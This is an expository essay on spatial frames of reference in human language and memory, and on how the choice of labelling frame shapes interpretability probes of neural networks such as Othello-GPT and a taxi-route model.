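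Pitt and Jang (2025), in *Spatial language and memory diverge in BaYaka hunter-gatherers*, report a gap in the same direction from the Congo basin. BaYaka adults rebuilt simple arrangements of objects from memory and later described the same arrangements aloud. They used body-based frames seven times more often in memory than in speech. The two measures were uncorrelated across individuals, so how a person described the objects did not predict how that person had rebuilt them.

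Other groups remember arrangements in a frame they seldom use in speech. *Reference frames in language and cognition* covers eleven populations whose speech favours neither the relative frame nor the geocentric one. Some mostly use intrinsic descriptions and others use all three frames freely. When people rebuilt a row of animals from memory, nine of the eleven populations preferred geocentric answers and none preferred relative ones. Yet in five of the eleven, people hardly ever used geocentric descriptions, so at least three populations showed this mismatch between memory and speech.

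The two exceptions were speakers of Mopan and of Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives. Many of them pointed the animals the same way in every round, whatever they had seen. This makes sense as an intrinsic solution, since it preserves only how the animals stand in relation to each other. It also casts some doubt on the original comparison of five communities, which excluded ten people for doing the same thing. Some of those people may have been using this third frame, which the task could not score.

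Where a community's speech clearly favours the relative or the geocentric frame, it still usually predicts what people there do from memory. The eleven populations are in the survey because their speech has no such preference. But the Hai||om show that speech can be a poor guide even where it clearly favours one frame, and outsiders may not know whether they can rely on it in a given community.

They can learn even less from the name of a language. Two of the nine geocentric populations were rural Spanish speakers, one in Mexico and one in Nicaragua. An earlier manuscript of *Reference frames in language and cognition* notes that the use of frames differs between dialects of Spanish, and even between communities that speak the same variety of Zapotec, a language of southern Mexico.

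### What a person's country predicts

The largest study of individual differences, *Cultural background shapes spatial reference frame proclivity* (Goeke, Kornpetpanee and colleagues, 2015), collected data from 1,823 people using an online navigation task in ten languages. Moving dots gave participants the impression of flying straight ahead through space, turning left, right, up or down, and flying straight again. Participants then chose which of four arrows pointed back to the start.

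If the flight turns right, people who imagine turning with it will feel that the starting point is behind them and to the right. Those who imagine still facing the original way will feel that it is behind them and to the left. Goeke and colleagues call the first answer egocentric and the second allocentric, and compare the second to the absolute frame. The comparison is loose because the only fixed direction is the one in which the flight began.

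After exclusions for age, incomplete answers and regions with few participants, 1,451 people remained. Of these, 686 gave allocentric answers at least three-quarters of the time, 462 gave egocentric answers at least that often, and 303 did neither. Some of those 303 switched frames according to whether the flight turned sideways or vertically, which is another case of a frame that depends on the axis.

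The region where people grew up predicted their answers. Most North Americans with a clear preference were allocentric, most Latin Americans were egocentric, and Europeans and Asians fell in between. Neither age nor gender had a reliable effect overall. But both strategies were common. Goeke and colleagues had to pool countries into four regions to get large enough groups, so the study provides little evidence about any one country. Most participants had some connection to a university.

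The direction of these differences is more surprising than their size. When tested at a table, the Berkeley students were mostly egocentric and the rural Spanish speakers of Mexico and Nicaragua were mostly geocentric. In the flight task, North Americans were the most allocentric group and Latin Americans the most egocentric. The two tasks had different participants, and rural villagers may have little in common with Latin Americans at universities. Even so, a preference measured on one task clearly doesn't establish how people in a region think about space in general.

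Scale is one reason tasks might differ. The manuscript points out that "Lake Erie is left of Buffalo" makes the description of a permanent fact depend on where an observer stands, while "my western arm hurts" identifies the arm only until the speaker turns round. Someone could sensibly use compass directions for the lake and left and right for the arm.

A person's group can still predict their frame very well for a single task at a single time. When the Dutch and Hai||om children rebuilt rows beside their schools, the two groups' responses barely overlapped. But anyone who had used that result, or the way the villagers talk, to guess how the 30 Hai||om adults would rebuild a row in 2023 would have been wrong about 28 of them. Language and nationality are therefore weak evidence of the frame a person thinks in, unless we also know the task, the axis and the date. We need the same details before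 we can call a frame a population's majority scheme.

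## What is lost when a description is moved from one frame to another?

Someone who thinks in one frame can often restate a description for someone who thinks in another. Converting a spatial description takes only a little arithmetic, so it is easy to see what the conversion requires and when it fails.

### The missing heading

Suppose a woman in a field sees a cup two metres to her right and one metre ahead of her. She can find its place on a map with this formula:

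world position = viewer's position + R(heading) × body-centred position

The body-centred position here is (2, 1), for two metres right and one metre ahead. R(heading) is a rotation that turns distances to the right and ahead into distances east and north. (It is unrelated to the R that stood for a spatial relation earlier.) If her heading is an angle θ, measured clockwise from north, the rotation works out as:

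- east = right × cos θ + ahead × sin θ
- north = ahead × cos θ − right × sin θ

Say she is 10 metres east and 5 metres north of a gate. The cup's place then depends on which way she faces:

| She faces | The cup, from where she stands | The cup, from the gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| North | 2 m east, 1 m north | 12 m east, 6 m north |
| East | 1 m east, 2 m south | 11 m east, 3 m north |
| South | 2 m west, 1 m south | 8 m east, 4 m north |
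| West | 1 m west, 2 m north | 9 m east, 7 m north |

If she wrote down her own position and "two metres right, one ahead" but not her heading, the cup could be at any of these four points, or anywhere else on a circle about 2.2 metres from her. Better wording can't narrow it down without her heading. Converting from the map back to her body also fails without it, because that uses the same rotation in reverse. A rough heading is still useful. If she is wrong by 10 degrees, she misplaces this cup by about 40 centimetres, though she would misplace a tree 100 metres away by about 17 metres.

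When a description relates two objects, as in "the fork is left of the spoon", the viewer has to know which way she was facing to turn "left" into a compass direction. She doesn't have to know where she was, because subtracting one object's position from the other's cancels out her own.

A missing heading is especially troublesome when someone combines observations made from different directions. Levinson describes an experiment in which participants saw a blue cone and a yellow cube on one table, then turned round and saw the yellow cube and a red cylinder on another. They went back to the first table, where the experimenter gave them the cone and asked them to place the cylinder. If the cube had been to the right of the cone, and the cylinder to the right of the cube, Dutch participants consistently put the cylinder to the right of the cone. But "right" had meant opposite compass directions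 at the two tables, so someone who reasons in compass directions, and remembers that the cylinder was farther from the cube than the cone was, will put the cylinder on the cone's left. Among the Tzeltal speakers who answered consistently, 90% used compass directions. Both answers are reasonable for toys on a table, but if the objects were three houses seen from opposite ends of a street, only an answer that allowed for the turn would be right.

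Animals face the same problem, and their brains seem to track heading separately. *Thinking of Oneself as Someone* describes a classic model of navigation in rodents whose parts closely match the terms of the formula. Vision supplies an object's distance and its direction from the animal's body. A head-direction system supplies the heading, which converts that direction into a fixed bearing. Another system tracks the animal's position, and combining this with the object's distance and bearing gives the object's place in the world. In humans, the conversion probably depends partly on the retrosplenial cortex, a region towards the back of the brain. *Differential hippocampal and retrosplenial involvement in egocentric-updating, rotation, and allocentric processing* cites a report that people with damage there lost their sense of heading, and *Neural responses in retrosplenial cortex associated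 with environmental alterations* cites difficulty after such damage in working out the direction from one landmark to another.

### Levinson's version of Molyneux's question

In 1690, William Molyneux wrote to the philosopher John Locke to ask whether a blind man who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch would recognise them by looking if he regained his sight. Levinson adapts this question to ask whether people can convert what they have stored in one frame of reference into another.

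In his example, a bottle stands at the front of a chair, to the right of the chair from the viewer's position and also north of it. Someone who remembers only that the bottle was at the chair's front can't work out later whether it was to the left or right, or north or south. Someone who remembers only "right of the chair" can't recover the compass direction, and someone who remembers only "north of the chair" can't recover left or right.

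Levinson allows two exceptions. People can convert a relative or an absolute description into an intrinsic one if they also remember which way the chair was facing. If the chair faced north and the bottle was north of it, the bottle was at the chair's front.

Each of these conversions needs an extra fact, which intrinsic descriptions can sometimes supply. Suppose a viewer remembers that the bottle was at the chair's front, that the chair was in front of her, and that she was at the chair's left side. All three descriptions are intrinsic, and together they imply that the bottle was to the left of the chair from her point of view. Conversion is difficult because a single description leaves things out, whichever frame it uses. Even a successful conversion to the intrinsic frame loses information. "At the chair's front" is compatible with every compass direction, so a listener who receives only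 that description can't recover the compass direction.

Levinson then uses the difficulty of conversion in an argument about the mind:

1. People cannot freely convert information from one frame into another.
2. Each sense uses only its own frame. Vision, for example, uses the viewer's, and touch uses the object's.
3. So people cannot pass spatial information from one sense to another.

The conclusion is false, because people can draw what they have felt and talk about what they have seen. Levinson thinks the first premise is obvious, so he rejects the second. At some level, each sense must be able to use more than one frame.

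He also concludes that a Tzeltal speaker who remembered a scene only from his own viewpoint could not describe it later, because Tzeltal has no systematic way to describe scenes from a viewpoint. People may need to talk about anything they see, so they have to store it in a frame their language provides.

This last step is weaker. Gallistel (2002), in *Language and Spatial Frames of Reference in Mind and Brain*, points out that brains constantly convert between frames. If a light flashes to the left of where someone is looking, their eyes must turn left to see it. But if their eyes have moved even farther left since the flash, they must now turn right. The brain works this out by combining the place where the light struck the retina with signals about how the eyes have moved since. Gallistel uses the example to question whether any human brain could do without either egocentric or allocentric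 coding, but it also shows that keeping the extra information gets round Levinson's first premise. A Tzeltal speaker could remember a scene from his own viewpoint, along with which way he was facing, and work out "uphill" when asked.

Levinson himself acknowledges that the senses might "annotate" experiences with whatever else a later conversion will need. His argument therefore shows that people must store something beyond a bare view from the body, but not that they must store it in the frame they speak in. This weaker conclusion makes it easier to explain why the BaYaka use body-based frames far more in memory than in speech.

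### The robot and the cup

The same problem arises when someone explains a machine's behaviour. Suppose a robot always puts a cup on the east side of a table. In an absolute frame, a single clause, "it puts the cup on the east side", explains this with 100% fidelity.

Suppose an observer describes the table from the robot's viewpoint, and the robot approaches equally often facing north, east, south and west. "It puts the cup on its right" is correct only when the robot faces north, so its fidelity is 25%. An exact relative rule needs four clauses, one for each heading: the cup goes on the robot's right when it faces north, on the far side when it faces east, on its left when it faces south, and on the near side when it faces west.

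With less varied test data, the short relative rule looks much better. Suppose the robot faces north in 90% of the trials, and the other three headings share the rest equally:

| Explanation | Fidelity, four headings equally often | Fidelity, 90% facing north |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On the east side | 100% | 100% |
| On its right | 25% | 90% |
| On its right if facing north, otherwise on its left | 50% | 93% |
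| The exact four-clause rule | 100% | 100% |

"On its right" is correct exactly when the robot faces north, so the score of 90% only measures how often the robot faced north during the test. Anyone who relied on the rule in a room where the robot mostly faced south would usually be wrong.

The observer is also less likely to look further when the data is skewed, because each extra clause adds only about three percentage points and may not seem worth the length. If the observer hasn't recorded the headings, the ten failures in every hundred trials will look like random slips by a robot that prefers its right, since they are spread about evenly over the left, far and near sides. Breaking the score down by heading would reveal the mistake immediately, but only someone who suspected that the heading mattered would think to do it.

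Compass directions lose this advantage when the habit depends on the robot's body. Suppose a second robot always puts the cup on its own right. The relative explanation needs one clause and has a fidelity of 100%. The absolute one needs four clauses: east when the robot faces north, south when it faces east, west when it faces south and north when it faces west. "On the east side" scores 25% on the even data and 90% on the skewed data, as "on its right" did for the first robot. If a third robot always put the cup next to a teapot's handle, the explanation would be long in the relative and absolute frames and short in the intrinsic frame. If a robot mixed frames, as many Tsimane' adults do, the shortest explanation would also have to mix them.

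Counting clauses is a crude way to measure length. If the first robot could approach from eight directions, the list would need eight clauses, but an observer comfortable with angles could replace it with one line that covers every heading: the cup goes 90 degrees minus the heading, measured clockwise from straight ahead. However, this line just applies the conversion formula to "east", and a reader who has to do the subtraction on every trial would be better off with the word itself.

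### Three kinds of loss

The robot can illustrate three different problems, which are worth separating because they have different remedies.

Sometimes a description can't be expressed in the new frame without added information. If the observer's log of the first robot contained only "right", "left", "near" and "far", nobody could extract the rule about the east side from it, however well they understood compass directions. The bottle and the chair are another example. The only remedy is to find the missing fact, perhaps by going back to a video and working out the heading from a window.

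Sometimes all the information is available, but the new frame takes more words to express it. An observer who has recorded the robot's headings, for example, has to write out four clauses. This can also happen within the absolute frame. Tzeltal has separate words for north ("downhill") and south ("uphill"), but a single word, "across", for both east and west. Speakers can add a landmark to specify which they mean. A robot that always used the north side of the table would therefore be easier to describe in Tzeltal than one that always used the east side.

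There is weak evidence that this affects memory. In one of Levinson's experiments, Tzeltal speakers looked at a card showing a small circle and a large circle, then turned round and picked the matching card from four laid in different orientations. They made more errors, or were less consistent, when the circles lay along the east–west line, as Levinson had expected from the missing words. But the east–west line also ran from near to far, while the north–south line ran from side to side. The Tsimane' experiments suggest that people tend to give egocentric answers on near-to-far lines whatever words they have, which could produce the same inconsistency.

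Finally, a rule can be easy to express and still be easily mistaken for a simpler or more familiar one. "On its right" is this kind of mistake when the robot nearly always faces north. Shusterman and Li found a similar case among English-speaking four-year-olds. They taught the children two invented words with sentences such as "This is your ZIV arm" and "This is your KERN arm". Most of the children took the words for fixed directions, though their first answers also fitted something like "left" and "right", which is what most adults would assume the words meant. The difference showed when the experimenters turned the children halfway round, and most of them then treated the ZIV arm as the KERN arm. One girl left the testing room to meet her mother, announced that she had learned ZIV and KERN, and pointed in the correct direction for each.

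Asking the children more questions before the turn would not have revealed what they meant, and neither would describing their answers in more detail. The remedy is to test cases where the two rules give different answers. Of the three problems, this one is the most dangerous for anyone writing explanations, because it is so hard to notice. People usually notice a missing heading when they try to do the conversion, and they can see when an explanation is long, but a wrong rule that scores 90% looks like a fairly good explanation.

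### If we can translate, are there really different schemes?

The philosopher Donald Davidson argues in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that talk of different conceptual schemes makes no sense. He links schemes to languages, so that people share a scheme if their languages can be translated into each other. A radically different scheme would then have to belong to a language that we couldn't translate.

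Davidson first considers a language that we couldn't translate at all. For it to express a rival scheme, its sentences would have to be largely true but untranslatable. He argues that we can't make sense of this idea. To state when a foreign sentence is true, we have to use a sentence of our own that translates it, so we don't understand truth in another language independently of translation.

Davidson then considers languages that we can translate only in part. Suppose a friend points at a ketch, a two-masted sailing boat, and calls it a yawl, which is a similar boat. He may have misjudged where the masts are, or he may use "yawl" differently. To interpret him at all, we have to assume that he is right about most things, and then choose the combination of meanings and beliefs that makes the best sense of what he says. Davidson thinks nothing in this process can force us to conclude that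 other people differ from us in their concepts rather than their beliefs. But he doesn't conclude that everyone shares one scheme, because if we can't make sense of schemes being different, we can't make sense of their being the same either.

Davidson remarks that different points of view make sense only if there is a common coordinate system on which to plot them, and that such a system undermines any claim that they are dramatically incomparable. The conversion formula provides such a system for English and Tzeltal, which is a good argument against the idea that their speakers live in incomparable spatial worlds. Levinson explains in English what "downhill" means in Tenejapa, and English speakers can learn it.

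Davidson's view is compatible with Levinson's claim that people can't freely convert between frames, because Davidson is concerned with whole languages and Levinson with the record of a particular scene. An English speaker may understand the word "north" perfectly and still be unable to tell you whether the bottle was north of the chair, because she didn't notice at the time.

Davidson's argument is also compatible with differences in length, and he accepts them. "What comes easily in one language may come hard in another," he writes. He also allows that a language may contain simple predicates that match no simple predicate in another. He thinks we can make sense of such mismatches when they are local, because we can translate enough of the rest of the language to describe them. "On the east side" and its four-clause equivalent in a relative frame are such a local mismatch.

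The same goes for salience, meaning how readily a description occurs to people. A good translation is true in the same circumstances as the original, but it may be harder to remember or apply, and people may be much less likely to think of it. The observer who settled on "on its right" could have understood the exact rule if someone had told him, but he had no reason to look for it. Such differences matter even when a perfect translation exists, because people have limited time and attention.

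A follower of Davidson could reply that these are differences of vocabulary or habit, and that "scheme" is too grand a word for them. That may be right, but the robot example doesn't depend on the word. W. V. O. Quine, whose notion of a scheme was one of Davidson's main targets, made a similar concession. *On Davidson's Refutation of Conceptual Schemes and Conceptual Relativism* (Wang, 2009) quotes his reply that instead of a very alien scheme he could have spoken of a language "awkward or baffling to translate". The robot example requires only that translation be awkward, which is a matter of degree.

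Wang argues that Davidson refuted only Quine's version of the idea, which identifies a scheme with a language, and that conceptual relativism, the view that what is true depends on the scheme, survives. Wang also notes that a single language can contain alternative schemes without relativism following. English, for example, has both "left" and "right" and the points of the compass. The robot example doesn't depend on relativism, because the cup is on the east side of the table whichever terms the observer uses.

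Quine also held that translation is indeterminate, meaning that rival translations could fit all the possible evidence equally well. The philosophers Gamester and Williams describe a related result, which they trace to Quine among others. We could reinterpret the name "Boris Johnson" as referring to a toothbrush, and if we made matching changes to the rest of the language, every sentence would still be true in exactly the same circumstances, so no observation could distinguish the two interpretations. By contrast, "on its right" and "on the east side" make different predictions as soon as the robot turns. A single trial with the robot facing south is enough to tell them apart, so an observer who chooses between them can be wrong.

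## Can the choice of frame hide what a neural network is doing?

Someone who looks inside a network can make the same mistake as someone who watches a robot from outside. A probe needs labels, which a person chooses. If the labels are in one frame and the network's activity follows another, the probe may do badly even though the network has the information. This happened with a network that predicts moves in a board game.

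### A network that saw only lists of moves

Othello is a two-player game played on a board of 64 squares. Black and White take turns placing a disc, and each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs flip to that colour, so a disc can change colour several times in a game.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as "E3", with no information about the board, the rules or the colour of the discs. The network was trained only to predict the next move. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. It had not simply memorised games, since another copy, trained on games that never began with C5 (one of the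 four possible openings), had an error rate of 0.02%.

It is hard to see how a network could do this without keeping track of the board, so Li and colleagues trained probes to read each square from the network's activity as black, white or empty. Their linear probe scored each label with a weighted sum of the activity values and picked the label with the highest score. Their non-linear probe was a small neural network, which can also combine the values in more complicated ways, such as multiplying them.

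The linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong at every layer, only slightly better than the 27% they got wrong on an untrained network. The best non-linear probe got 1.7% wrong. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a simple linear form. They also altered the network's activity until the probe reported that one disc had flipped, and the network's predicted moves changed to match the altered board.

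### Black and white, or mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the linear probe and changed the labels. They labelled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. A black disc is "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's. These are the accuracies at the best layer:

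| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A little arithmetic explains the pattern. Let ownership be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let the turn be +1 for Black's and −1 for White's. If black is +1 and white is −1, then:

colour = ownership × turn

For example, a disc that is "yours" (−1) on White's turn (−1) is black (+1), because −1 × −1 = +1. If the network represents ownership and turn as separate quantities, a linear probe can't recover the colour, because it can only add them. Any weight that makes "mine" count towards black on Black's turns also makes it count towards black on White's turns, when it should count towards white. A non-linear probe can recover the colour because it can multiply the two quantities.

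The turn plays the same role here as the heading does in converting left and right into east and west. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) calls the mine-and-yours view "egocentric". This is only an analogy, since the labels identify a disc's owner, not its location.

Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network uses this information. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", they added the probe's "mine" direction to the network's activity at every layer. They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. Over 1,000 positions, the network made an average of 2.72 errors without the intervention and 0.10 with it. The same method could also erase a disc, which left an average of 0.02 errors.

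The network's attention heads, the components that collect information from earlier moves, provide further support. Some heads always collect information from the current player's moves, and others always from the opponent's. These heads therefore switch between Black's moves and White's every turn, whereas a head that tracked Black's moves would stay with them throughout the game.

### How much did the first labels hide?

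The non-linear probe recovered nearly all of the information even with the black-and-white labels, which hid only its linear form. The new labels made edits to the network only slightly more accurate, because edits based on the non-linear probe already left just 0.12 errors. But they made editing simpler, replacing several rounds of optimisation with a single addition. A linear description also makes it easier to trace which parts of the network contribute to the representation.

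If Li and colleagues had tried only linear probes, the black-and-white labels would have hidden much more. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares probe scores with what someone could predict from the input alone. A baseline that records who placed each disc and ignores flips gets 80% of squares right. The linear black-and-white probe gets 74%, so it provides no evidence that the network tracks flips. A linear probe with the labels "mine" and "theirs" gets 99%, against a baseline of 81%.

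Garg's own non-linear probes for black and white closed only 45% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, or about 89% accuracy. This is well below the 98.7% in the table, possibly because the probes were trained differently. So a non-linear probe reduces the risk from badly chosen labels but doesn't eliminate it.

The labels also matter when researchers try to explain individual neurons, the small units that make up a network. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) looked for short rules that predict when each neuron is active, such as when one square is empty, the next is "theirs" and the one after that is "mine". In one layer, rules like this accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. If the squares were labelled "black" and "white" instead, each rule about ownership would need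 two versions, one for each player's turn, just as the robot's rule needed a clause for each heading.

To check the rules, Singh and colleagues switched off the neurons that detect a given pattern. For squares away from the centre, the probability of the matching move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases. When the same move was legal because of a different pattern, this happened in only 0.8% of cases. The rules seem to describe something real, but the effect is incomplete. More than half of the neurons in that layer also have no good short rule. Some of these neurons might have a short rule in other terms, or they might only make sense as a group.

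### What later work found about use

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own versions of the network and got nearly the same result, with linear probes about 76% accurate using the old labels and 99.5% accurate using the new ones. But when they edited one layer at a time, the edits worked mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits to the last two layers had no effect on the predicted moves, although the probes were about as accurate there as in any other layer.

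This is weaker evidence against the new labels than it looks. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) notes that a network of this type may read and write the same information at several layers, so an effective edit may have to change several at once. Nanda and colleagues also found that the predictions changed only when they edited enough layers. But the need to edit several layers can't explain another of Hazineh and colleagues' results. A network with only one layer also had a linear representation of "mine" and "yours", and editing it did not change the network's moves in the expected way, so a frame can fit a network's activity well without driving its behaviour.

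Even in the full-sized network, the board is only part of the explanation. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network often settles on the legal moves before the layer where the probe first reads the whole board correctly. They suggest that the network also uses shortcuts when few squares are empty.

### Everyone already has "mine" and "yours"

Othello-GPT is a good example of researchers choosing an unhelpful frame, but it doesn't show that a majority scheme can hide a strategy that is clear only in a minority scheme. "Mine" and "yours" are familiar to everyone who plays board games. Hazineh and colleagues say most people would picture the board in black and white, which is plausible, but they did not survey any players. The researchers already had both sets of concepts, and the improvement came from switching from black and white to "mine" and "yours".

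This is the weaker kind of hiding, where people could have expressed the right description but didn't think of it. To show that a minority scheme matters, a study would need to find a network whose strategy is short to describe in terms of, say, uphill and downhill but long to describe in terms of left and right, and then show that people who think in left and right are more likely to miss it. None of the network studies described here does this.

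The case does give a good reason to distrust the usual rule, stated in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), that a large gap between linear and non-linear probes indicates a non-linear representation. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) draws this conclusion about a language model that moves around a grid, because linear probes reconstruct the grid with only 39.1% accuracy and non-linear probes do better. That may be right, but the same gap could appear if the model tracked the grid relative to its own position while the probe's labels were fixed to the grid. It would make sense to try both kinds of labels before settling on an answer.

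Nanda and colleagues describe the danger as "projecting our preconceptions". They imagine a neuron that holds the squared distance between two objects, a quantity in Newton's law of gravity. The neuron represents squared distance linearly but distance non-linearly. Whether a representation counts as linear therefore depends on what someone is trying to read from it.

### Probing for left and right, or east and west

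In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) looked for spatial frames in the networks of simulated agents that search for food and water and avoid predators in an arena of 96 by 96 squares. An agent sees only the squares around it, so it has to remember where things are.

They trained linear probes on the agent's internal activity to predict its position a given number of steps in the past or future. One set of probes used allocentric coordinates, measured from the agent's starting point along the fixed axes of the arena. The other used egocentric coordinates, measured relative to the agent's body. The allocentric probes beat chance up to 50 to 100 steps in either direction, while the egocentric probes did no better than chance.

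This result is weaker evidence for the allocentric frame than it appears. As an extra training task, the agents had to report their position in that frame, relative to their starting point. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues removed that task, the allocentric probes no longer beat chance either. The arenas also all had the same orientation, so the agents never had to work out which way was north in a new place.

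The third problem is the one from Othello. To convert a movement from compass directions into body-centred ones, a probe has to multiply it by the sine and cosine of the heading, which a linear probe can't do. An agent could represent its movement and heading perfectly, and a linear probe for body-centred directions could still perform at chance. The result shows that body-centred positions are not available in a simple linear form, but a non-linear probe would be needed to tell whether the information is missing.

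Earlier researchers drew a street map from the moves of a network trained on random taxi routes through Manhattan. The result was so tangled that they concluded the network had no coherent map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked at the same network's internal activity instead. At one layer, they could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. They also found a set of directions in the activity that represents the bearing from the taxi to its destination, and they could estimate this bearing with a median error of 18 degrees.

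The network uses this compass. When Beckmann and colleagues set it to a direction they chose, the taxi followed that direction over the next 12 moves, again with a median error of 18 degrees. When they removed the compass, the taxi still made legal turns but became much worse at reaching distant destinations.

This is stronger evidence of use than the foraging study provides, but it is weak evidence that the network favors one frame over another. The network receives each move as a compass direction, such as "N" or "SW", so it does not have to track the taxi's heading. A network trained on "left", "right" and "straight on" would have to track the heading to form a compass-based frame, so finding one there would be more surprising.

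Training can also affect how clearly a frame shows up in a network. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) compares networks trained on different spatial tasks. In one trained to forage on a grid, linear probes for the grid's coordinates reach an R² of about 0.93. (R² is the share of variation a probe accounts for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.) Networks trained to find shortest paths lack such a clear allocentric map. They may have no map, or one that is easier to read in other coordinates.

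In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) probed two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, with spatial puzzles in English, Chinese and Arabic. Linear probes reached an R² of up to 0.38 for the position of one thing relative to another and up to 0.46 for absolute coordinates, but stayed around zero for orientation. The relative positions come from puzzles such as "A is left of B, B is above C", while the absolute coordinates come from lists of movements. Because the tasks differ, the scores don't show that the models encode absolute coordinates more strongly than relative positions. A fair comparison would use both sets of labels for the same puzzles.

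*SpatialProbe* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models that handle both pictures and text. It examined whether linear probes could read a property from a model's activity, whether the activity changed correctly when the question described a movement or rotation, and whether editing that activity changed the answer. Position passed all three tests. The direction an object faces could be read, but the models had trouble updating it after a described rotation. Whether two blocks fit together was hard to read. Because these results are about which properties the models represent, they don't settle which frame the models use, but the method would be well suited to comparing frames.

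### Why a constant heading can't decide

If every picture of a cup comes from a camera that faces north, the labels "left" and "west" are interchangeable, as they were for the robot that always faced north. Training a probe on either set of labels therefore gives the same result. More pictures from that camera won't help us tell which frame the network uses, and neither will an intervention, because pushing the activity towards "left" is the same edit as pushing it towards "west".

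The same is true of coordinates and of any other fixed heading. When the heading is fixed, the sine and cosine in the conversion formula are constants, so east and north are weighted sums of right and ahead. So if a linear probe can read one object's position relative to another in one frame, it can read it equally well in the other.

Othello-GPT could have misled researchers in this way too. On Black's turns, every black disc is "mine". If Li and colleagues had used only positions where Black was about to move, their linear probes would have done as well as the later ones, and "the network represents black and white" would have seemed a complete explanation. On White's turns, the same probes would have been wrong about nearly every disc.

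A few pictures from another direction help only a little. Suppose the network's activity holds two things, whether the cup is in the west or the east and whether the camera faces north or south. The cup is equally often on each side:

| Pictures facing north | Linear probe for west and east | Best linear probe for left and right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 100% | 95% |
| 50% | 100% | 75% |

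There are four combinations of side and heading, and a linear probe for left and right can get at most three of them right. It scores highest when the one it gets wrong is among the rarest. If 90% of the pictures face north, this lowers its accuracy by only five percentage points, which a researcher could easily mistake for noise. If all four combinations are equally common, its accuracy drops by 25 points, to 75%. This matches the Othello figure only by coincidence, since squares there can also be empty. A non-linear probe could score 100% in every row with either set of labels, so it would show no difference between them.

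Ordinary photographs are a poor source of data for this purpose because they usually come with no record of which way the camera was facing. Distance and height in the picture also overlap, because objects on the ground tend to appear higher the farther away they are. *Why Far Looks Up* (2026) measures whether models' internal directions for "far" and "above" are linked as a result.

### How to test several frames at once

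A fair test of several frames would combine parts of these studies:

1. **Label the same inputs in every frame.** For a picture of a cup and a chair, this means recording whether the cup is to the left of the chair, west of it or at its front. The labels should also allow mixtures, since people often use one frame for left and right and another for near and far.
2. **Choose inputs on which the frames disagree.** The camera, the objects and the compass should all turn independently. Wang and colleagues use a picture of a man and a bag in which the camera's frame and the man's frame give opposite answers. A good test set would consist largely of cases like this, with each frame's answers equally common.
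3. **Fit probes of equal capacity.** Each frame should get the same type of probe, the same amount of training data and the same number of labels. Otherwise a frame could win because its probe was more powerful or its task was easier. Fitting both linear and non-linear probes shows whether a low score reflects missing information or only its form.
4. **Add control tasks.** The same probes should also be trained on an untrained network and on shuffled labels, to show how much they can learn without help from the network's training. Garg's baseline is needed separately for each frame, because the input may give one of them away, as the compass moves do in the taxi network.
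5. **Intervene in each frame.** Yang and colleagues compare each edit with a random edit of the same size, which shows whether the direction of the edit matters or whether any disturbance would do.
6. **Compare the results on new headings.** A description that fits the network should keep working when the camera or robot faces a way that was absent from the training data.

Interventions are essential because a probe can score highly on information that doesn't affect a network's behaviour. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies small networks that process nested brackets. A probe could read how deeply nested a bracket was, with a correlation of 0.67, but removing that information did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task.

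Researchers have to test an intervention on a robot at more than one heading. Suppose they find that editing its activity along one direction makes it put the cup on its left, to the west, when it faces north. They then turn the robot to face south and make the same edit. If the robot puts the cup on its left again, the edit works in the relative frame. If it puts the cup on its right, which is now west, the edit works in the absolute frame.

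A simpler version needs only one probe. Researchers could train it entirely on pictures that face north and then test it on pictures that face south. Its answers will tend to match either camera-relative directions or compass directions, or become inconsistent. This is the human turning task applied to a network, so researchers should also move the landmarks in some pictures to distinguish the effect of landmarks from that of compass direction.

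This test can suggest that the researchers' list is missing a frame, but no version of it can find the missing one. If non-linear probes do well in every frame on the list and linear probes do badly in all of them, as in the first results from Othello-GPT, the network may have a non-linear representation, or it may have a simple one in a frame that nobody has tried yet.

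## Whose concepts do explanation methods and AI models use today?

The researchers who write such a test supply its list of frames. The concepts in other explanation methods also come from somebody, though it isn't always obvious who.

### Where the concepts come from

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an image classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras. A common method is to collect a set of pictures that show stripes and a set of random pictures, then train a linear probe to tell them apart from the network's activity. The probe gives a direction in that activity that stands for "striped". If pushing the activity along that direction raises the network's score for "zebra", the network is probably sensitive to stripes when it recognises zebras.

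As with any probe, the researcher's own concepts shape the list of things to test, but they also shape the choice of example pictures, which is easier to overlook. An English speaker and a Hausa speaker could both test the concept "the cat is in front of the tree", using pictures of cats behind trees as the contrast. Each one's "in front" pictures would be the other's "behind" pictures, so they would find opposite directions in the same network. Both would get a clean result and give it the same name.

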